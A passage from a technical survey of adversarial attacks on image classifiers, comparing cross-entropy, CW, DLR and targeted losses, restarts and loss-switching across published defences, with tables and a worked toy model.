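| Feature scattering | 69.35 | 44.89 | 51.82 | 42.16 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05 | 50.85 | 52.87 | 45.07 |
| Sensible adversarial learning | 60.61 | 46.32 | 50.54 | 39.91 |
| Bilateral training | 61.20 | 44.73 | 46.36 | 39.39 |

MD left accuracy 7 to 11 points lower than DLR did. ODI also beat DLR on all four defences, although it uses an unnormalised margin and small steps. An attacker can therefore get past these defences without scale invariance, and a different starting point can be enough. Ma and colleagues also report CW scores, but these are within 0.3 points of PGD on CE and far above Croce and Hein's CW scores for the same defences. On feature scattering, for example, Ma and colleagues report 69.56% and Croce and Hein report 51.6%. Ma and colleagues do not explain the difference, so their CW scores are poor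 evidence about the gap between CW and DLR.

A longer PGD search did not match the decomposition. With 100 restarts of 400 steps, PGD still left accuracy at 70.70% on adversarial interpolation, measured on 1,000 images. The MD losses also raised the success rate of SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs at nearby points, from 24.8% to 40.3% on adversarial interpolation and from 28.2% to 45.6% on feature scattering. SPSA never computes the network's gradient, so errors in computing it cannot be the whole problem.

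However, the comparison with PGD changes both the loss and the step size. Ma and colleagues tried first stages of 5 to 50 steps but did not report a run that used the full margin throughout with the same large, shrinking steps. Croce and Hein's results show that large steps alone can lower the CW score on adversarial interpolation by 9 points. This would explain part of MD's gain, but probably not all of it, because PGD on CW with steps of 2ε left accuracy at 57.87% on that defence, while MD left it at 45.07%.

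Ma and colleagues tested the role of label smoothing by training the same architecture with and without it. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent.

| Training | PGD on CE | MD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary, with label smoothing | 10.86 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial | 45.32 | 44.70 |
| Adversarial, with label smoothing | 51.15 | 44.54 |

Label smoothing made both networks look more robust to PGD but barely changed their accuracy under MD. It also raised the imbalance ratio. This is good evidence that label smoothing makes the CE attack overestimate robustness. However, smoothing changes both the size of the logits and the balance of the gradients, so the experiment does not show which change is responsible. The link to sensible adversarial learning is weaker, because Ma and colleagues infer that its probability threshold has a similar effect but did not test this with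 a training experiment.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio cannot predict how much PGD overestimates robustness. A network trained with MART, another variant of adversarial training, had a higher ratio than the sensible learning network, yet PGD overestimated its robustness by only 4 points relative to MD, compared with 21 for sensible learning. Ma and colleagues also point out that the ratio changes during an attack.

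Label smoothing also gives a reason to expect DLR to beat CW on some of these networks. The DLR gradient puts little weight on the true class when the second and third classes nearly tie. For logits of (2.2, 0.1, 0), with the true class first, the weights are in the ratio −0.1 to 2.2 to −2.1. DLR therefore nearly drops the −z_y term that Ma and colleagues found to be dominant. This follows from the formulas, but Ma and colleagues did not test it in their experiments.

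The usual checks for gradient masking would have missed the problem. On networks from all four methods, PGD beat the single-step fast gradient sign method, and attacks with an unlimited perturbation budget succeeded 100% of the time. Adversarial examples transferred from other networks did worse than PGD, as did SPSA. Sampling 100,000 random points around each of 1,000 images that PGD had failed to break produced no adversarial examples. Croce and Hein noticed that repeated steps of size 2ε succeeded, but this was not among the usual checks.

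### Normalised outputs and the Jitter loss

Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, studied 19 defended CIFAR-10 networks, none of them among the five above. On four of the 19, PGD on cross-entropy overestimated robustness by more than 7 points compared with stronger attacks. Those four had unusual outputs or gradients:

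- The network of Mustafa and colleagues had very large logits. Its average confidence, like that of an MMA network, was 0.948, against 0.666 for typical networks.
- The networks of Jin and Rinard and of Pang and colleagues had logits close to zero and never gave any class a probability above 0.51.
- The gradients of the MMA network and of the network of Pang and colleagues had an irregular geometry, in that they looked much the same for images that are easy to attack and images that are hard to attack.

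With only four such networks, this is a correlation and not a test of what causes the failures.

Their Jitter loss first rescales the logits and applies the softmax:

ẑ = softmax( α · z / max_i |z_i| )

Here α is a constant that the attacker tunes. The loss is the Euclidean distance between ẑ and the vector with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere, with random noise added to make the attack try more classes. Once the attack has succeeded, the loss also rewards smaller perturbations. Like DLR, the rescaled output does not depend on s(x).

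Jitter was the strongest of four losses on all 19 networks. Its lead over the second-best loss was at most 2.3 points on 18 of them and 13.8 points on Jin and Rinard's network, where APGD gave these results:

| Loss | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| CE | 52.33 |
| CW | 47.78 |
| DLR | 21.33 |
| CE with rescaled logits | 18.29 |
| Jitter | 7.54 |

This is the closest the study comes to testing the scale explanation. Both losses without normalisation left about 50%, and both simple losses with normalisation left about 20%. A uniformly small scale cannot explain CW's failure, because it would not change the sign steps. Concentrating cross-entropy on the most likely classes doesn't obviously explain the gain either, since CW already puts all its weight on the true class and the runner-up. Rescaled cross-entropy also gives the third class no special role, so a scale that varies with the input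 remains a plausible cause. However, this inference rests on one network, and Schwinn and colleagues did not measure how the scale changed during the attack.

Their other results show that extreme logits do not by themselves weaken CW. On the network with very large logits, CW left a robust accuracy of only 0.10%. On Pang and colleagues' network, which has small logits, CW left 55.44% and DLR left 56.28%. CW was stronger than DLR on 16 of the 19 networks, usually by less than a percentage point.

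### Small logit margins in importance-weighted training

Another group of defences gives more weight during training to images near the decision boundary. These defences produce small logit margins, meaning that the true class's logit is only slightly larger than the next largest. GAIRAT measures closeness to the boundary by how few PGD steps it takes to cause an error, and MAIL by the difference between the true class's probability and the largest wrong one. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2022) compares these methods with standard adversarial training and with MMA, which stops perturbing a training image as soon as the network misclassifies it.

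With standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the training images formed two groups, one with large margins and one with margins near zero. With the other methods, nearly all the margins clustered near zero. The first column of the table gives the average CW loss on perturbed training images at the end of training, and the other columns give robust accuracy on test images in per cent.

| Training | Average CW loss | PGD on CE | PGD on CW | AutoAttack |
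|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | −3.66 | 52.5 | 50.0 | 48.0 |
| GAIRAT | −0.26 | 62.0 | 40.0 | 37.7 |
| MAIL | −0.03 | 55.0 | 42.1 | 39.6 |
| MMA | 0.56 | 51.6 | 51.0 | 37.2 |

Kanai and colleagues conclude that small margins make these networks vulnerable. In their theory, a correct prediction is certain to survive any perturbation within ε if the true class's lead is at least (L + L_y)ε, where L_y limits how fast the true logit can change and L is the largest such limit for any class. Doubling every logit doubles both the lead and the limits. A small lead is therefore a sign of danger only if it is small relative to these limits, and a CW value near 0 does not show that an attack is close to success.

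On GAIRAT and MAIL, small margins made attacks using cross-entropy overestimate robustness, but CW came within 2.5 points of AutoAttack. Kanai and colleagues attribute the models' apparent robustness under PGD to small cross-entropy gradients. PGD's sign steps ignore the gradient's size unless its entries underflow, so its direction is a more likely cause. SPSA reduced GAIRAT's accuracy to 47.4%, well below the 62.0% under PGD on cross-entropy, which is a standard sign of gradient masking.

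CW failed on MMA, where it left robust accuracy 13.8 points higher than AutoAttack did. Ma and colleagues count MMA among the defences with imbalanced gradients, and its stopping rule resembles that of sensible adversarial learning. But on the MMA network that Croce and Hein attacked, APGD left robust accuracy at 50.25% with CW and 50.26% with DLR. Imbalanced gradients can therefore hinder both losses equally, so they do not by themselves explain why DLR did better on the other five networks.

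## One attack followed step by step

CW and DLR can both fail on the same input when they push it toward a class it cannot reach within the perturbation budget. Working through a three-class model by hand shows how the loss determines which class an attack moves toward.

### A three-class model

The input is a single number x. It starts at 0, and the attacker may move it anywhere between −1 and 1. The logits are

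z_y = 2

z_a = 1 + 0.5x

z_b = 0.5 − 2x

Class a has the second-highest logit at the start, but its logit never exceeds 1.5 within the budget. Class b's logit starts lower and exceeds the true class's once x falls below −0.75, so all adversarial examples lie between −1 and −0.75.

| x | z_a | z_b | CE | CW | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.05 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| −0.75 | 0.625 | 2 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
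| −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.51 | −1.1 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.46 | −1 | −0.67 |
| 1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.49 | −0.5 | −0.14 |

At x = 0, the CW loss is z_a − 2, which increases to the right. PGD moves right to x = 1 and stops there with a margin of −0.5, so the attack fails. With the DLR loss, PGD also moves right. This raises the logit of class a and lowers that of class b, and both changes increase DLR because its gradient also pushes the runner-up and the third class apart. The logit of class b, the only class that could have produced an error, ends up 3.5 below that of the true class.

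The slope of cross-entropy is 0.5p_a − 2p_b. At the start, class a is more probable than class b (0.23 against 0.14), but the logit of class b changes four times as fast with x. The slope is therefore −0.16, so PGD moves left to x = −1, where the network predicts class b.

With a random start, the attack can succeed using either margin loss, CW or DLR. Both losses change direction at x = −0.2, where classes a and b tie, and succeed from any start to the left of that point. Cross-entropy changes direction at x = 0.35, so it succeeds from any start to the left of 0.35. If the start is uniformly random between −1 and 1, CW and DLR each succeed 40% of the time and cross-entropy 68%. With five independent starts, the chance of at least one success is 92% for each margin loss and 99.6% for cross-entropy. The step size doesn't affect these figures because every step moves x farther from the turning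 point.

### Cross-entropy at larger scales

Multiplying every logit by 10 makes cross-entropy fail from x = 0 as well. The true class then leads by 10, and p_a is about 0.00005, which single precision can store easily, so underflow is not the cause. The larger scale changes the direction of the gradient. To see why, write cross-entropy as

CE(x, y) = log(1 + e^M), where M = log(Σ_{i≠y} e^{z_i}) − z_y

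M is a smoothed version of the CW loss that replaces the largest wrong logit with the log-sum-exp of all the wrong logits. Cross-entropy rises whenever M does, so the two give the same sign steps in exact arithmetic. With K classes, M exceeds CW by at most log(K − 1). If we multiply the logits by s, M/s exceeds the original CW loss by at most log(K − 1)/s, so it approaches that loss as s grows. At x = 0, CW is −1 and M is −0.53. Multiplying the logits by 10 brings M/10 to −0.9993.

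| Logits multiplied by | Turning point of CE | Share of random starts that succeed | Result from x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 95% | success |
| 1 | 0.35 | 68% | success |
| 10 | −0.14 | 43% | failure |
| 100 | −0.19 | 40% | failure |

Cross-entropy succeeds from x = 0 only if the factor is below 2.8, and it succeeds from every starting point if the factor is below 0.46. Rescaling the logits, as MIFPE does, can therefore change which class an attack moves toward, even on a network where rounding and underflow have no effect.

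### Commitment to a class

With small steps on the CW loss, the runner-up class changes only if moving toward the current runner-up raises another class's logit even faster. In the toy model, raising class a's logit lowers class b's, so the runner-up never changes.

The gradients of CW and DLR jump when the runner-up class changes. At x = −0.2, the slope of CW jumps from −2 on the left to 0.5 on the right, and the slope of DLR jumps from −2.27 to 2.27, while the slope of cross-entropy changes gradually. On an image, a change of runner-up can reverse the sign step for many pixels at once.

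At the decision boundary, x = −0.75, the two margin losses agree again. DLR's slope there is CW's slope divided by 1.375, the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. The losses differ once the attack succeeds. If the budget let x fall without limit, CW would keep growing by 2 per unit, but DLR would level off at 0.8. On networks where the true class falls to third place, DLR stays at 1 and its gradient is zero.

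Cross-entropy can fail where the CW loss succeeds. Consider a four-class model with z_y = 2, z_a = 1 + 1.2x and two identical classes with logits of 0.9 − x. Starting from x = 0, the CW attack increases x and succeeds at x = 1, where class a's logit reaches 2.2. The cross-entropy attack decreases x because the two identical classes together contribute more to the gradient than class a does, and it fails because their logits reach only 1.9 at x = −1. An attack using cross-entropy also fails to find an error in the linear example from *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*.

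Spreading the effort is costlier when there are many wrong classes. Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, call the problem class drift and study it in attacks that use the network's outputs but not its gradients. One of them is Square Attack, the random search in AutoAttack, which tries changes to random square patches. On an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50, with an l-infinity budget of 8/255 and 15,000 iterations, it gave these success rates:

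| Objective | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 85.0% |
| Cross-entropy, then targeted at the leading wrong class | 98.0% |
| Margin loss | 98.7% |

Committing early helped here because the attack could usually reach the leading class. Tariolle and Yger got almost the same benefit by targeting the runner-up on the original image, with no exploration. Targeting a random class cut the success rate to 53%, below the 81% of an ordinary untargeted cross-entropy run with 10,000 iterations. On two adversarially trained networks, targeting made no significant difference. On the larger one, about 40 of the 50 test images were either easy to attack or never successfully attacked during the run.

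### Runner-up changes and restarts in real attacks

In *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022), Yamamura, Sato and colleagues tracked the runner-up class during attacks on defended networks. They compared APGD with their own attack, Auto Conjugate Gradient (ACG), using the CW loss for both. ACG uses APGD's step-size rule but adds a multiple of its previous search direction to the current gradient before taking the sign of each component. The multiple depends on how much the gradient has just changed.

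The runner-up class changed more often under ACG than under APGD, and ACG found adversarial examples for more images on 63 of 64 networks. On about three quarters of the networks, a single ACG run did at least as well as five APGD runs. The differences were small. On the 17 CIFAR-100 networks, with five restarts for each attack, ACG's success rate ranged from 0.2 points lower than APGD's to 1.0 point higher. APGD's success rate levelled off early in the run, while ACG's was still rising at the end, so a plateau doesn't mean an attack has found every error it could.

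This fits the toy model, where an attack fails by staying with the wrong class. It doesn't prove that the switching caused the gains, because ACG also moved farther between steps, which could help by itself. *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) credits ACG with producing varied outputs in a single run, while most other methods need restarts to do so.

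Restarts help less on real networks than in the toy model, where a random start changes the logits a great deal. *Diversity Can Be Transferred* (Tashiro, Song and Ermon, 2020) reports that, on a defended CIFAR-10 network, the logits of uniformly random starting points were only 0.38 apart on average. This is as if every restart in the toy model began close to x = 0. It is consistent with Mądry and colleagues' finding that 100,000 restarts ended at much the same loss.

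The remedy, output-diversified initialisation (ODI), draws a random weight between −1 and 1 for each class and takes two steps that increase the weighted sum of the logits. This raised the average distance to 6.41, compared with 0.43 for the same number of PGD steps. In the toy model, a random weighting moves x left half the time, so if the steps carry x past −0.2, CW succeeds from half of the starts on average.

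Tashiro and colleagues compared random and diversified starts with equal computation and 20 restarts. Robust accuracy fell from 46.06% to 44.45% on CIFAR-10 and from 43.5% to 42.3% on ImageNet, but only from 90.31% to 90.21% on MNIST. A tuned version of the attack reached 44.00% on the CIFAR-10 network with 3,000 gradient steps per image. An attack that targets the wrong classes in turn had taken 180,000 steps to reach 44.03%.

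### Switching losses during a run

An attack can also avoid an early mistake by starting with one loss and finishing with another. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos, 2022) motivates this with a linear three-class model in two dimensions, and reports that PGD gets stuck on the CW loss but succeeds on cross-entropy. No attack could succeed with the printed numbers, because the nearest error is at an l2 distance of 0.50 and the stated budget is 0.4. With a budget of 0.6, the same weights and input do give the reported result, with CW stopping at a margin of −0.09 and cross-entropy crossing the boundary.

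They then attacked 25 defended networks with 100 steps of PGD, starting from the original image. In the two-stage version, the attack switches to the second loss after 50 steps and continues from the current point. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent for four of the CIFAR-10 networks. In the last column, cross-entropy and CW each run for 50 steps from the original image, and an image counts as broken if either succeeds.

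| Network | CE | CW | CE, then CW | CW, then CE | Separate runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom and colleagues | 52.24 | 52.59 | 50.29 | 50.95 | 50.75 |
| TRADES | 55.47 | 54.21 | 53.45 | 53.76 | 53.68 |
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion | 47.14 | 46.62 | 44.56 | 44.94 | 44.81 |
| GAIRAT | 66.67 | 60.40 | 59.78 | 60.16 | 60.14 |

Starting with cross-entropy and switching to CW beat using either loss alone on all 25 networks. On the 15 CIFAR-10 networks, it lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.05 points more than the better single loss did. Running the two losses separately achieved about three quarters of that gain, so most of the benefit comes from trying both losses, and a smaller part comes from letting CW continue where cross-entropy stopped.

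The order of the losses matters, as the toy model predicts. If cross-entropy runs first, it moves x left from 0, and CW can then finish the attack. If CW runs first, it moves x to 1, where cross-entropy also pushes x right, and the attack fails. On all 15 CIFAR-10 networks, running CW first was slightly worse than running the two losses separately, so cross-entropy did better from the original image than from the point CW had reached. Switching from CW to DLR changed robust accuracy by no more than 0.06 points relative to the better of the two, as one would expect if both losses usually move the image toward the same class.

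On all 15 networks, adding the two losses at every step did worse than switching between them. One possible reason, based on the toy model, is that CW's slope at x = 0 is three times as steep as cross-entropy's, so a weighted average moves left only if cross-entropy has more than 75% of the weight.

Antoniou and colleagues also measured the distance between successive points. It shrank during attacks with a single loss and jumped when the loss changed, which they interpret as a wider search. The jump shows that the new loss moves the image in a different direction, but the evidence that this direction is better comes from the robust accuracies.

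### A single step of cross-entropy

*Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) gives cross-entropy a much smaller role. APGD computes one gradient before its main loop. The paper's Variant A computes this gradient from cross-entropy and all later ones from DLR, so on a network without randomness, cross-entropy directly determines only the first step. That step has size 2ε and, in the toy model, would move x from 0 to −1, where the DLR value already indicates a successful attack.

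Variant B reverses the two losses. Variant A+ starts the main loop with a few steps that push the input away from its tenth most likely class, until the choice of that class stops changing, and then returns to ordinary DLR. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent on four defended WideResNet-28-10 networks under an l-infinity budget of 8/255. The last column gives the results for APGD with targeted DLR.

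| Dataset | CE | DLR | A: CE, then DLR | A+ | B: DLR, then CE | Targeted DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.28 | 68.23 | 67.67 | 67.44 | 69.55 | 67.29 |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.06 | 39.59 | 39.00 | 38.94 | 43.01 | 38.81 |
| SVHN | 68.27 | 66.21 | 65.11 | 64.72 | 67.51 | 64.02 |
| TinyImageNet | 37.43 | 32.52 | 31.44 | 31.40 | 36.45 | 31.28 |

Variant A beat DLR on all 12 networks in the full experiment, by 0.2 to 1.1 points, without taking longer to run. On the CIFAR-10 network above, both took about 276 seconds, while targeted DLR took 1,938. Variant A+ did slightly better than Variant A on every network.

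The figures support Al-Najjar and Jelasity's conclusion that DLR is the better loss for the main search, but not their other conclusion from the weakness of Variant B, that cross-entropy is the better loss for the start. Variant B uses cross-entropy for almost the whole run, so the fair comparison is with APGD using cross-entropy alone. Variant B beat that attack by 0.3 to 1.1 points on all eight networks where they tested both. Changing the loss for the first gradient helped by similar amounts whether the change was from cross-entropy to DLR or from DLR to cross-entropy.

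The way APGD records its best point could also explain some of Variant A's gain. The attack returns to that point whenever it halves the step size. Cross-entropy is never negative, while DLR is negative until the attack succeeds. If the code keeps the initial cross-entropy value as the best loss, the starting point will outrank every later point that is still correctly classified, and each halving would send the search back to the start. Al-Najjar and Jelasity do not say whether they recompute the initial value with DLR.

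### A temporary second term

The Guided Adversarial Margin Attack (GAMA) changes its loss gradually. Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, designed it for cases in which the first gradient leads toward the wrong class. With p for the probabilities at the current point and p⁰ for those at the reference point, the attack maximises

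max_{i≠y} p_i − p_y + λ Σ_i (p_i − p_i⁰)²

The weight λ starts at 50 and falls linearly to zero over the first 25 of 100 steps, leaving only the probability margin. The gradient of the squared term weights each class's probability in proportion to how far that probability has already moved, so the term reinforces early changes, much as momentum does. In the toy model, this would not correct the mistake, because the probability margin also moves the attack right from x = 0, and the squared term would strengthen that move.

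On a TRADES network, the authors tested the parts of the attack one at a time, with a single run of 100 steps:

| Attack | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| PGD on cross-entropy | 55.61 |
| PGD on the logit margin (CW) | 54.19 |
| PGD on the probability margin | 53.94 |
| PGD on the probability margin and squared term | 53.73 |
| Complete GAMA attack | 53.29 |

Most of the improvement comes from switching from cross-entropy to a margin. With only 10 steps, the complete attack (54.95%) was no better than the probability margin alone (54.87%).

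Antoniou and colleagues suggest that GAMA works because its loss changes during the run, with the squared term dominating early and the margin later. They suggest the same of the margin decomposition attack, which Ma and colleagues designed to overcome imbalanced gradients. Under the same step schedule, a three-stage attack with cross-entropy, CW and DLR did better than margin decomposition on 13 of 15 networks, although none of its losses isolates a single logit. However, none of the 15 networks was trained with feature scattering, adversarial interpolation, sensible adversarial learning or bilateral training, so the result doesn't explain why margin decomposition worked so well on those defences.

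### What loss curves reveal

An attack can fail even when its loss curve is smooth and levels off, so the loss plots that attackers often use to judge a run can mislead them. In the toy model, the loss in a cross-entropy run from x = 0.5 rises steadily from 0.44 to 0.49 and stays there, although a point in the permitted range has a loss of 1.05. The CW run from x = 0 also stalls, after cutting the true class's lead over the runner-up from 1 to 0.5.

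In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded full attack trajectories on small Fashion-MNIST networks, which classify greyscale images of clothing. The attack was 20-step PGD on cross-entropy, so the study cannot compare loss functions. Durgule adversarially trained one network with an l-infinity budget of 0.1 and another with 0.2, then followed the attack on 3,000 correctly classified images for each. The average loss curves looked alike and ended at 0.388 and 0.440. Robust accuracy was 8.35% for the first network and 68.24% for the second, so Durgule concludes that average loss does not reliably indicate robustness.

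The comparison mixes two budgets: the loss curves come from attacks with a budget of 0.1, and the two accuracies from attacks with a budget of 0.2. At 0.1, the robust accuracies were 72.98% and 75.26%, so similar loss curves are to be expected. The experiment shows that a loss curve recorded at one budget is weak evidence of robustness at a larger one. It does not show that networks with very different robustness produce the same curve under the same attack.

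Durgule also recorded the step at which each image was first misclassified, which separated the networks more clearly. The undefended network mostly failed after the first update, the network trained at 0.1 failed at widely varying steps, and the network trained at 0.2 never misclassified many of the images. An average loss can rise because the loss keeps growing on images that are already misclassified, whereas the step of the first error depends only on the predictions. Neither measure shows which class an attack is moving toward, so to detect a run stuck on an unreachable runner-up, the attacker would also have to record the runner-up at each step.

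## Aiming at each wrong class in turn

An untargeted attack can spend its whole run pushing toward a runner-up class that it cannot reach within the perturbation budget. One remedy is to run a separate attack toward each wrong class and count the image as broken if any attack causes an error. On most defended networks, this lowers robust accuracy more than switching between CW and DLR does, but it takes more computation.

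### Untargeted and targeted DLR on the same networks

Croce and Hein attacked 45 defended networks with the untargeted and targeted versions of DLR, using 100 iterations of APGD per run. The untargeted attack had five random restarts. The targeted attack made one run toward each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image, which leaves out 990 wrong classes on ImageNet.

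The targeted attack was stronger on 35 of the 36 CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks. Robust accuracy fell from 62.03% to 56.27% on a network by Alayrac and colleagues and from 46.03% to 44.28% on one by Mądry and colleagues. The average reduction over the 36 networks was 3.4 points and the median was 2.5. On the defence whose logits jump abruptly, the targeted attack instead left robust accuracy 1.07 points higher.

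The choice between CW and DLR usually matters less than whether the attack targets each wrong class in turn. With untargeted APGD, DLR is ahead by an average of 0.9 points over 43 networks, but that whole lead comes from five defences on which CW did especially badly. On the other 38 networks, the published averages imply that CW was ahead by about 0.6 points. Targeting lowered robust accuracy by an average of 2.3 points on the 31 CIFAR and ImageNet networks outside that group of five.

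The next table compares the two choices on those five defences and two others. The last two columns show how many points each change lowered robust accuracy by.

| Defence | Untargeted DLR (%) | Targeted DLR (%) | From untargeted to targeted DLR | From CW to DLR, both untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scattering | 48.96 | 37.29 | 11.7 | 2.6 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 49.40 | 37.54 | 11.9 | 15.0 |
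| Sensible adversarial learning (Kim and Wang) | 48.41 | 35.93 | 12.5 | 4.6 |
| Bilateral training, network 1 | 40.33 | 33.61 | 6.7 | 14.4 |
| Bilateral training, network 2 | 36.58 | 29.73 | 6.9 | 27.2 |
| MMA | 50.26 | 41.74 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| Neural level sets | 44.50 | 41.16 | 3.3 | about −4 |

On the MMA network, untargeted attacks with CW and DLR were equally weak, and only targeted attacks found the adversarial examples they missed. On adversarial interpolation and the two bilateral networks, the choice of loss mattered more than targeting. On Neural level sets, an untargeted CW attack reduced robust accuracy to about 40%, which was lower than even targeted DLR achieved.

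The two DLR attacks in this comparison also differ in computation, since the targeted attack could take 900 steps per image and the untargeted one only 500. But extra steps alone do not guarantee a stronger attack. On MNIST, the targeted attack was weaker on six of nine networks, by up to 1.4 points, stronger on two and equal on one.

Croce and Hein made the same comparison for FAB, an attack in AutoAttack that looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. On the 32 CIFAR-10 networks where they tested both attacks, targeting lowered robust accuracy by an average of 0.8 points for FAB and 3.4 for DLR. Targeting may have helped FAB less because untargeted FAB already computes an approximate boundary for every wrong class at each step.

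### The argument for one logit difference per class

Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, had proposed targeting every class before DLR existed. Their MultiTargeted attack is PGD with a different target t at each restart and the loss

L_t(x) = z_t − z_y

The CW loss is the largest of these differences. Its maximum over the permitted images is therefore the largest of the separate maxima:

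max over x of CW(x, y) = max over t of ( max over x of L_t(x) )

This identity holds for any network, so splitting the problem by class loses nothing if each search finds its own maximum. Splitting can also make each search easier.

On a linear network, L_t is a linear function of the pixels. If w is its gradient, one sign step of size ε from the original image raises L_t by ε times the sum of the absolute values of w's entries. Ignoring the limits on valid pixel values, no other perturbation within l-infinity distance ε can raise it more. The CW loss on the same network is the maximum of several linear functions, so it can have local maxima where PGD stops without causing an error. Cross-entropy can also have such maxima.

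Gowal and colleagues prove that MultiTargeted finds an optimal attack within K − 1 restarts if the permitted set is convex and the logits are linear over it. The proof does not extend to targeted DLR, because the divisor makes that loss non-linear even on a linear network.

In their one-dimensional example, which is much like the earlier three-class model, two restarts of untargeted PGD on the CW loss succeed 75% of the time. MultiTargeted uses one restart for each wrong class and always succeeds. In a second version, where the reachable class is rarely the runner-up, two untargeted restarts succeed only 25% of the time.

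Such cases were uncommon when Gowal and colleagues generated a million one-dimensional linear classifiers with three classes and random weights. Where an adversarial example existed, untargeted PGD with two restarts found one 96.16% of the time. It always succeeded if both wrong classes were reachable, and 92.39% of the time if only one was. They expected targeting to help most against good defences, because these leave few wrong classes reachable.

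On trained networks, they ran both attacks for the same number of gradient steps, 1.8 million per image on MNIST and 180,000 on CIFAR-10. They tuned untargeted PGD's settings for each network but kept MultiTargeted's fixed. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Untargeted PGD | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 88.21 | 88.43 |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 44.51 | 44.05 |
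| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 53.70 | 53.07 |

With equal budgets, the gains on CIFAR-10 were only about half a point, so part of the larger gain that Croce and Hein measured may come from the extra steps. But on the CIFAR-10 networks, one MultiTargeted restart per class was more effective than hundreds of untargeted restarts, which soon stopped finding new adversarial examples.

Gowal and colleagues attribute the MNIST result to the shape of the network's logits. They collected logit gradients at a hundred random points around test images. On the CIFAR-10 networks, these gradients lay mostly along a few directions, as they would on a nearly linear network. On the MNIST network they were more varied. Even a search toward one class can then get stuck, so it helps to start from many points. A smaller MNIST network was closer to linear, and MultiTargeted did better on it. This fits Croce and Hein's MNIST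 results, where the untargeted attack had five starting points and the targeted attack had one for each class.

Targeting also changed a comparison between two ImageNet defences. Under untargeted PGD, a ResNet-152 with added denoising layers looked more robust than an ordinary ResNet-152 with the same kind of adversarial training. Under MultiTargeted, with a budget of 16/255, the two were about equally robust. An untargeted attack can overestimate one defence's advantage over another when that defence leaves fewer reachable classes.

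### Choosing only the likeliest targets

Most of the runs in a fully targeted attack go toward classes that were never likely to win. The Minimum-Margin attack, which Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*, avoids many of them. It works as follows:

1. Rank the wrong classes by their probability on the original image.
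2. Run 20 steps toward the first class on the list, using the loss z_t − z_y and the step-size rule of APGD.
3. If the network now makes an error, stop. Otherwise, start again from the original image with the next class.
4. Give up after three classes.

Compared with attacking every wrong class, this reduced the running time by 76% on CIFAR-10 and by 98.5% on CIFAR-100, which has 99 wrong classes. The three likeliest targets accounted for about 99% of the successes found by attacking every target.

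Gao and colleagues compared the attack with AutoAttack on adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent and running time in seconds for CIFAR-10 and for SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Time | SVHN | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on CW, 20 steps | 49.95 | 62 | 54.50 | 164 |
| Minimum-Margin, 3 classes, 20 steps each | 46.69 | 126 | 49.15 | 332 |
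| Minimum-Margin, 9 classes, 100 steps each | 46.11 | 1,421 | 47.29 | 4,431 |
| AutoAttack with untargeted DLR and FAB | 46.43 | 3,885 | 48.44 | 11,146 |
| AutoAttack with targeted DLR and FAB | 46.12 | 5,970 | 47.36 | 25,116 |

They report that the short version performs comparably to AutoAttack with 3% of the computation. That comparison is with the untargeted ensemble, but the AutoAttack that Croce and Hein recommend uses the targeted versions. Compared with the targeted ensemble, the short attack took 2% of the time on CIFAR-10 but left robust accuracy 0.6 points higher, and on SVHN 1.8 points higher. The long version matched the targeted ensemble in at most about a quarter of the time. These networks all had standard adversarial training, so the table does not show how the attack performs against defences that mask gradients.

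Gao and colleagues also tested whether the logit difference needs a divisor. They attacked the CIFAR-10 network with 20-step PGD and seven versions of the targeted loss. The network misclassified this many of the 10,000 test images after each attack:

| Scaling of z_t − z_y | Misclassified images |
|---|---|
| None | 5,219 |
| Difference of softmax probabilities | 5,172 |
| Divided by z_y | 5,165 |
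| Divided by z_y + z_t | 5,165 |
| Divided by the largest minus the smallest logit | 5,121 |
| Divided as in targeted DLR | 5,078 |
| Difference of sigmoids of the two logits | 4,820 |

Dividing by the DLR denominator lowered the attack's success rate by 1.4 percentage points. The plain difference broke 143 images that the scaled loss missed, and missed only two that the scaled loss broke. Targeting therefore helped on this network without scale invariance. The test covers only one network and a fixed step size, so scaling may still help on the defences where untargeted DLR beat CW.

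In 20-step PGD attacks on four datasets, switching from cross-entropy to the CW loss raised the success rate by 0.9 to 3.2 percentage points. Replacing CW with a separate logit difference for each wrong class added another 1.8 to 2.5 points but required more runs.

The step-size rule contributed less. With three targets and 20 steps on CIFAR-10, a well-chosen fixed step of 2/255 left robust accuracy at 46.92%, compared with 46.69% for the adaptive rule. A smaller fixed step of 0.003 left it at 48.23%.

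### When only the target class counts

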